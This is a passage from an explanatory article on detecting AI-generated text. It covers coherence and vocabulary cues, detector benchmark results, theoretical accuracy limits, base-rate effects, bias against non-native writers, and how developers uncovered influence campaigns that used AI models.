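The variance for human text averaged between 0.6 and 2.5 millionths in the four older collections, but 1.1 thousandths in the test with newer models, roughly 440 to 1,900 times as much. Human writing can't plausibly differ that much between collections, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations. Comparisons within each set may still be sound, but variances can't be compared across the two sets.

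The measure also depends on embeddings from a basic version of RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words rather than to compare sentences. It may give nearly all pairs of sentences high similarity scores. The detector links two distant sentences if their similarity is above 0.6, but moving this cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This would be expected if almost every pair scored above 0.7.

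Human texts can also have the supposed machine pattern. In a small test with BBC news articles, the detector's false positive rate was 25%. Park and Kim point out that edited news also restates its topic and follows a set structure.

The results for texts under 500 characters are harder to interpret. The false positive rate was 64% in the test with Claude, 71% with Gemini and 18% with GPT-5. False positives depend only on the human texts, so the same detector should have produced the same rate on the same human texts each time, as it nearly did for full-length texts. The percentages are consistent with 83 human and 42 generated texts in each test. Either the human texts differed between tests or the researchers used different trained copies of the detector. Short texts are clearly a problem, since one pair of similar sentences can change the whole measurement, but these figures don't show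 that the problem is smaller for GPT-5.

Another experiment suggests that the detector relies heavily on wording. Park and Kim had Claude paraphrase human texts, and in the test with Claude's own writing, the detector labelled 88% of the paraphrases as generated. They think the rewriting gave the texts Claude's pattern of transitions. That may be part of the explanation, but paraphrasing shouldn't so easily mislead a detector that relied mainly on topic.

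### Vocabulary across thirty models

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They kept the MAGE texts in which a model continued a human opening and added texts from three newer models, for a total of 30 models. They calculated 284 features of each text and trained a simple classifier on those features.

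The results below use F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged texts that really belong to a class) with recall *R* (the share of that class the detector finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is the average of the F1 for human text and the F1 for generated text. The "same family" column shows scores for a classifier trained on the family it was tested on, and the last column shows scores for one trained on the other six families.

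| Family | Same family | Other six families |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| EleutherAI | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| BigScience | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.624 |

The average AUROC fell only from 0.985 to 0.957, so the average drop is less serious than it looks. As with Longformer, the classifiers still ranked the texts well, and most of their errors came from where the threshold was set. Each test also probably had several times as many human texts as texts from the one model family, so even a moderate false positive rate would flag many human texts as machine-written and produce a low F1.

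OpenAI's text was the exception, since training on other families' text worked better than training on OpenAI's own. El Attar and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's text has features common to many models. The six other families also provided more training examples, which may have helped.

To see which features carried over, the researchers removed them one group at a time. Removing lexical richness lowered F1 for every unseen family, by between 3 and 18 points. Removing the two measures of information, compressibility and entropy, lowered F1 by 1 to 2.5 points, and removing the "semantic" group lowered it by at most 0.2 points.

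The experiment provides no evidence for or against coherence as a cue, because none of the 284 features compares one sentence with another or checks whether the end of a text shares a subject with its beginning. The semantic features count hedging words such as "perhaps" and the dictionary meanings of a text's words. Compressibility comes closest to measuring coherence, because a text that repeats itself compresses well, but a text can repeat phrases and still change subject.

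The lexical richness group also has a problem. Two of its three features are straightforward: the ratio of different words to total words, and the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The third counts words that occur only once in the whole training or test set, so it depends on which other texts are in the set. In a test with four new kinds of text, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote counterparts to the same human texts. If both models used the same unusual word for the same subject, it no longer counted as unique. This could make the human texts look richer for reasons unrelated to how any one text was written. A person with a single document would also have no set to compare it with.

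In that test, the three lexical richness features alone had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.811 for all 284 features and 0.575 for the remaining features. Their success may come at least partly from how the researchers built the collection.

The same test includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent model in any of these comparisons. Using all the features, the AUROC was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though most of the generators in the training data were years older. Some differences in wording have therefore lasted, but their usefulness depends heavily on the kind of text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the F1 was 0.99 on news articles, about 0.81 on film reviews and medical answers, and 0.44 on dialogues.

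### When a detector learns the collection

A detector can also fail on a new family because it never learned much about machine writing. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two public collections: PAN, which consists of essays, news and fiction, and COLING, which covers a wider range, including peer reviews and scientific papers. The best classifier trained on PAN had an F1 for generated text of 97.3 out of 100 when tested on PAN, but the classifiers trained on PAN scored between 67 and 77 on COLING.

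Those cross-collection scores are even weaker than they look. In the researchers' sample of 10,000 COLING test texts, 62.8% were generated, so a program that flagged every text there would have an F1 of 77.

The classifiers trained on PAN relied most on the variety of parts of speech, while those trained on COLING relied on the number of paragraphs and on how well the text compressed. Of the COLING texts that the classifier labelled correctly, the typical generated text had one paragraph and the typical human text had 17, a difference that anyone could reverse by changing the paragraph breaks.

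Pudasaini and colleagues then tested the best classifier from each collection on text from three models released after both collections. The table gives the percentage of generated texts each classifier missed.

| Generator | Trained on PAN | Trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4 | 18.4 |

The model that was hardest to detect depended on the training collection, so these results can't show that one family writes more like people than another. The COLING column also makes its classifier look better than it is, because a detector that flags most human writing will miss little machine writing. This test had no human texts, but in the sample of 10,000, the same classifier had wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). The PAN classifier's false positive rate was 6% on its own collection, which makes its low miss rates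 for DeepSeek and Gemini more impressive.

Their averages also show that the simplest measure of lexical richness, the number of different words divided by the total, isn't consistently higher or lower for generated text. The ratio was higher for generated text than for human text in PAN (0.59 against 0.56), lower in COLING (0.61 against 0.63), and the same in a third collection, Ghostbuster. It usually falls as a text gets longer, and the texts differed in length, so the figures don't reflect vocabulary alone.

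On Ghostbuster, the best single classifier trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64, while averaging the probabilities from four classifiers gave 95. Some evidence of machine authorship evidently carried over, at least to these texts by GPT-3.5 and Claude, although the single classifier made poor use of it.

### Has the coherence cue reversed?

In 2019, a text that drifted off topic was more likely to be machine-written. Park and Kim assume the opposite, listing topic drift, changes of mood and uneven revision as reasons why human writing is irregular. If they are right, a digression is now weak evidence of a human author.

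GPT-5's low variance fits this idea, and so do some of the averages from Pudasaini and colleagues, who measured how similar neighbouring paragraphs were by comparing their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Average similarity was higher for generated text than for human text in PAN (0.25 against 0.20) and COLING (0.08 against 0.05), but slightly lower in Ghostbuster (0.21 against 0.22).

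Paragraph length may explain much of this. In COLING, generated text has roughly 63 words per paragraph and human text has 37 (average word count divided by average paragraph count). Longer paragraphs are more likely to share words. In Ghostbuster, where the paragraph lengths were more alike, the difference in similarity almost disappeared.

Scantamburlo, Mezzanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Delta*, looked for the same kind of focus in dialogue. Their program matches a text's words to about 200 themes, then subtracts the second most common theme's share of the matched words from the most common theme's share. If 12% of the matched words concern food and 5% concern travel, the result is 0.07. The average for dialogues by three small OpenAI models was more than twice the human average.

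The human dialogues came from scripts for the television series *Friends*, the works of Shakespeare and Reddit threads about ChatGPT. Some of the generated dialogues came from requests to discuss a particular subject, which would keep almost anyone on one theme. The difference would be stronger evidence if people had received the same requests. Scantamburlo and colleagues also describe it as numerically small.

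Writing over several years shows a similar contrast. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares writing by 412 authors with generated texts matched by year and type. The human writing usually changed more in meaning from year to year, while the generated text changed more in vocabulary. But this drift is between documents, and an author who writes about ferries one year and gardening the next can stay on topic in both.

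The evidence for a reversal is suggestive, but none of it directly compares how far people and current models wander within one text. A simpler explanation is that early models drifted off topic and later ones mostly stopped. If so, measures of topic should show little difference between human and generated text, and the direction of any difference should depend on the genre and how researchers chose the texts. Tian and colleagues' result for news in 2024 fits this explanation well, since the sequence of nouns was almost useless there. The newer story tests also fit, because the main errors in them are contradictions rather than topical drift.

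A third possibility is that coherence still separates people from models but researchers have measured it badly. Tian and colleagues' shuffled news events support this, because the order of events carried information that the vocabulary didn't. So does an experiment by Ilinykh and others with film images, described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. The combined coherence score was 0.50 for 60 human stories and between 0.32 and 0.45 for five models from different families. People scored higher on four of the five measures, including the one for topic change. With instructions to attend to every image, the human score was 0.48 and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.46.

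The human stories were also much less predictable. Their perplexity under Qwen3-VL, one of the five models, was 13.6, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for stories by the other four. Both old cues therefore held in their original direction for every family in the test. This is the best evidence against a general reversal, because the people and the models had the same task, but it is limited to short stories about pictures, and the score covers more than staying on topic.

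Gemini's high variance could support any of the three explanations. Park and Kim's usual explanation is that models restate topics, which would make Gemini's text too repetitive. But when they discuss Gemini, they blame abrupt changes of topic between sentences, which would be the same fault found in older models. Someone would have to read the texts to determine which explanation is right.

Simple changes of subject were most likely a temporary fault of earlier models. That would explain why the differences in topic are weak and inconsistent, without assuming that people now drift more than models do. Coherence in a wider sense, such as how events follow from each other and whether characters persist, may well be a lasting difference. It's still possible that people drift more than particular models, such as GPT-5, but a reader who doesn't know which model might have written a text has no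 good reason to treat a digression as evidence for or against a human author.

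## How much can a weak cue prove about a single text?

A weak cue can make it more or less likely that a model wrote a text, but it can't prove it either way. Its weight depends on how often people's writing has the same property and on how common generated text is. When only one essay in ten comes from a model, most of the essays a weak cue flags may have been written by people.

### A limit on every detector

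In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. If every possible text were sorted into a "machine" pile and a "human" pile in the way that best separates the two sources, TV would be the share of generated texts that end up in the machine pile minus the share of human texts that end up there. If those shares are 85% and 5%, TV is 0.8. TV is 0 if people and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

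A detector with a threshold also sorts texts into two piles, so the share of generated texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that adding this up over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

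If TV is 0.8, the limit is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32, or 0.98. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 81% of generated texts when TV is 0.8, or more than 21% when TV is 0.2.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of all texts come from a model, even the best possible detector mislabels (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 10% when TV is 0.8 and 40% when it is 0.2. A better algorithm can get closer to this rate but can't go below it, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Rewriting generated text to avoid detection can make it more like human text, which lowers TV and raises the minimum error rate.

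Nobody can measure TV over all possible texts, but the formula gives a lower bound on it from a detector's AUROC. Tang and colleagues' context-gain method had an AUROC of 0.96 on text from GPT-OSS-120B, which requires a TV of at least 0.72, so human and generated text in that collection were still far apart. This result is weak evidence about other collections. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. Generated text also varies with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

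A detector that uses only one cue can't do better than one that uses the whole text, and usually does much worse. Reducing a text to a single number can remove differences between human and generated writing but can't add any. On Tian and colleagues' news stories, for example, nouns alone were almost useless for detection, while events worked well. A single cue like drift is unlikely to reach the AUROC limit for its own TV, because every text would have to either identify its source with certainty or provide no evidence at all, and drift varies by degree.

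### When does more text help?

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a limit on one text isn't a limit on many. Their example is a Twitter account that either a person or a bot might run. An investigator can collect many posts from it, and each adds some evidence. For *n* independent posts, when *n* is large, the total variation distance is roughly

$$\text{TV}_n\approx 1-e^{-nC}$$

where *C*, the Chernoff information, measures how easy it is to distinguish the two sources from one post. As long as *C* is above zero, TV approaches 1 as the posts accumulate.

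Suppose a cue flags 60% of generated posts and 10% of human ones, which gives it a TV of 0.5. An investigator takes ten independent posts from each account and suspects any account with at least four flagged posts. This rule catches 94.5% of the accounts run by a model and wrongly flags 1.3% of those run by people. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so a cue with a TV of 0.05 needs about a hundred times as many posts as one with a TV of 0.5.

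The researchers also tested news and Wikipedia passages against GPT-2's imitations of them. A simple classifier that used word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed two bell curves of equal width and the passages gave independent evidence, a second passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The way the researchers built the pairs, or trained the classifier on them, probably also helped.

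More text doesn't help if human and machine writing don't differ on the cue. If a model stays on topic exactly as well as people do, for example, topic drift can't distinguish its writing from theirs, however long the sample.

Extra texts also add much less when they aren't independent. A student who writes one wandering essay will probably write more, so a cue that flags ten of them has mostly detected the same habit ten times. Sentences within one essay depend on each other even more, because they share a subject and a plan. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples and found that the number of samples needed rises with the dependence. Schnell is more cautious about longer texts, concluding that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error rate won't necessarily approach zero without further assumptions about how human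 and generated text differ.

### When most essays are honest

A teacher usually wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a model. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that came from a model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are generated, and a cue flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated essays | 60 | 40 | 100 |
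| Human-written essays | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The cue flags 150 essays, and people wrote 90 of them, so 60% of the accusations would be false. A flag still raises the chance that a model wrote the essay from 10% to 40%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 5%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of generated texts flagged}}{\text{share of human texts flagged}}$$

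Before the flag, the odds that an essay is generated are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The cue flags 60% of generated essays and 10% of human ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 6. That gives two generated essays for every three human ones, so a flag is right 40% of the time. With the same cue, a flag would be right about 6% of the time if only 1% of the essays were generated, and about 86% of the time if half were.

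If a tenth of the essays are generated and a cue catches 60% of them, 95% of the accusations will be right only if the cue flags no more than about 3 or 4 of every 1,000 human essays. At this base rate, even a reader who is right about nine times in ten, as the experienced readers were, would accuse as many innocent writers as guilty ones.

A second cue helps, though probably less than it appears to. If it had the same rates as the first and was independent of it, a text with both would have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of coming from a model. But drift and predictable wording aren't independent, because cautious sampling reduces drift and makes wording more predictable. Generated texts with both are therefore rarer than the separate rates suggest. That lowers the 80% figure, unless human texts with both fall below their expected rate by at least the same proportion.

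When a detector displays "98% AI-generated", that figure may not be the probability that a model wrote the essay. Schnell explains that it might be a rescaled score, a rank among reference texts or an estimate of how many sentences look generated. A real probability would have to take account of how common generated essays are in that class, and a real 100% would mean that no person could have written the essay. A developer who calibrates a detector on equal numbers of human and generated texts can't assume that its percentages will be right in a class where few students use a model.

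### Which people get flagged?

First drafts often wander because the writer is still working out what to say, and notes can jump between subjects because they only need to make sense to the writer. A cue based on drift would flag much of this writing. Other coherence measures can wrongly flag edited prose too. Park and Kim's detector did so for a quarter of a small set of BBC articles, and it also did badly on short texts.

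Predictable wording is common in genres with fixed conventions. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes research in which detectors were especially likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers, presumably because these sections are formal and formulaic. In medical informatics, false positive rates reached about 8% for some types of journal.

People writing in a second language can also produce predictable text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 91 practice or exam essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese education forum. For comparison, the researchers used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays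 and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of them. (The forensic linguistics review attributes a rate of nearly 98% to a single detector, but 89 out of 91 is the share that at least one of the seven flagged.)

The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. To test whether word choice caused the flags, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell to 11.8%, even though ChatGPT had now helped write the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The drop is stronger evidence than the rise, because flagging an essay that ChatGPT has just rewritten isn't clearly a mistake.

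Liang and colleagues' comparison has some weaknesses. The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, and the children's mistakes may have made their essays look less predictable. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. But the researchers then analysed professional writing, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Perplexity was also significantly lower in abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language, even after the researchers allowed for the papers' review scores.

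Later tests suggest that the bias depends on the detector and the text. Turnitin, a company that sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which describes Turnitin's response, also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors and readers mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's. Schnell also discusses a study led by a different Jiang from the one behind SPADE. The researchers built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native writers.

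These results are compatible with Liang and colleagues' findings. A detector trained on essays from one exam can learn how second-language writers typically answer its questions, whereas a general detector with a fixed perplexity threshold can't. *Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that, in comparisons between groups, higher scores for non-native writers might come from their subjects, disciplines or individual habits. It therefore compares the same academic documents before and after professional editing, which keeps the author and content the same.

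The writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged may also change as detectors change. Shan and colleagues found that recent models used a more varied vocabulary than people. A detector trained on such text might be less likely to flag a second-language writer with a limited vocabulary and more likely to flag someone with an unusually large one.

### Fake news, spam and influence campaigns

A text written by a model isn't necessarily deceptive. Honest people use models too, and propagandists also copy articles or write their own. In the campaigns that AI developers described in 2025 and 2026, investigators relied mainly on account records and patterns of behaviour. The text itself sometimes helped, but the developers' reports don't mention topical drift or overly predictable wording as the clue.

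OpenAI generally looks at patterns in how people misuse its models rather than at isolated exchanges, according to the October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that people who misuse its models typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom use only one platform.

People running a campaign can also reveal who they are through their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. In another case, a person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request invented news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. They then turned the output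 into audio and video, which a text detector can't analyze.

Textual evidence helped Anthropic uncover a network of about 70 fake news sites. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. In a separate case, investigators found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had written. This evidence came from comparing texts, so it would have been just as useful if every article had stayed on topic.

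In one case, strange wording was a clue to the writer's language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. OpenAI's models hadn't generated the articles on the institute's website, one of which called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that someone had probably used machine translation on a Slavic original. The phrase stood out because it was so improbable, whereas many detectors look for predictable wording.

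OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's other articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes with the wrong author's name. A detector of generated text that correctly labelled this copied academic writing as human would have missed the deception.

The same problem applies to a campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, but Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what it published was original research by local employees. They apparently didn't know who they were working for. The same OpenAI investigation uncovered an Iranian network with seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*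 (2026). Articles give a detector more text, but putting a human author's name on a generated article doesn't change how predictable its wording is.

Many campaigns use texts too short to wander off topic. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose users requested short social media comments. Some posed as complaints from ordinary Americans about data centres raising electricity prices. The evidence included prompts in Simplified Chinese, uploaded work reports, and interactions between the users' social media accounts. Investigators linked one group to other fake accounts that apparently hadn't posted any text from OpenAI's models. Comment spam, such as that produced by an operation apparently based in the Philippines in OpenAI's June 2025 report, gives readers just as little chance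 to notice a change of subject.

These reports probably understate how useful text is to people outside the AI companies. Developers can see their users' accounts and requests, so they may find a campaign while its operators are still building it, as WDBO notes in its coverage of Anthropic's findings. Social media companies can usually detect one only after its posts start to circulate. If the operators run an open model on their own computers, no developer has records of their requests. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour such models.

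In that situation, a weak cue could help investigators decide which accounts to examine. Suppose they collect ten posts from each of 1,000 accounts, 100 of them run by a model, and use the earlier rule to list every account with at least four flagged posts. The list would include about 95 accounts run by a model and 12 run by people, which they could then check for shared posting times, websites or creation dates. The actual list would contain more mistakes, because posts by the same person share that person's habits. For short comments, the cue would also have to come from wording.
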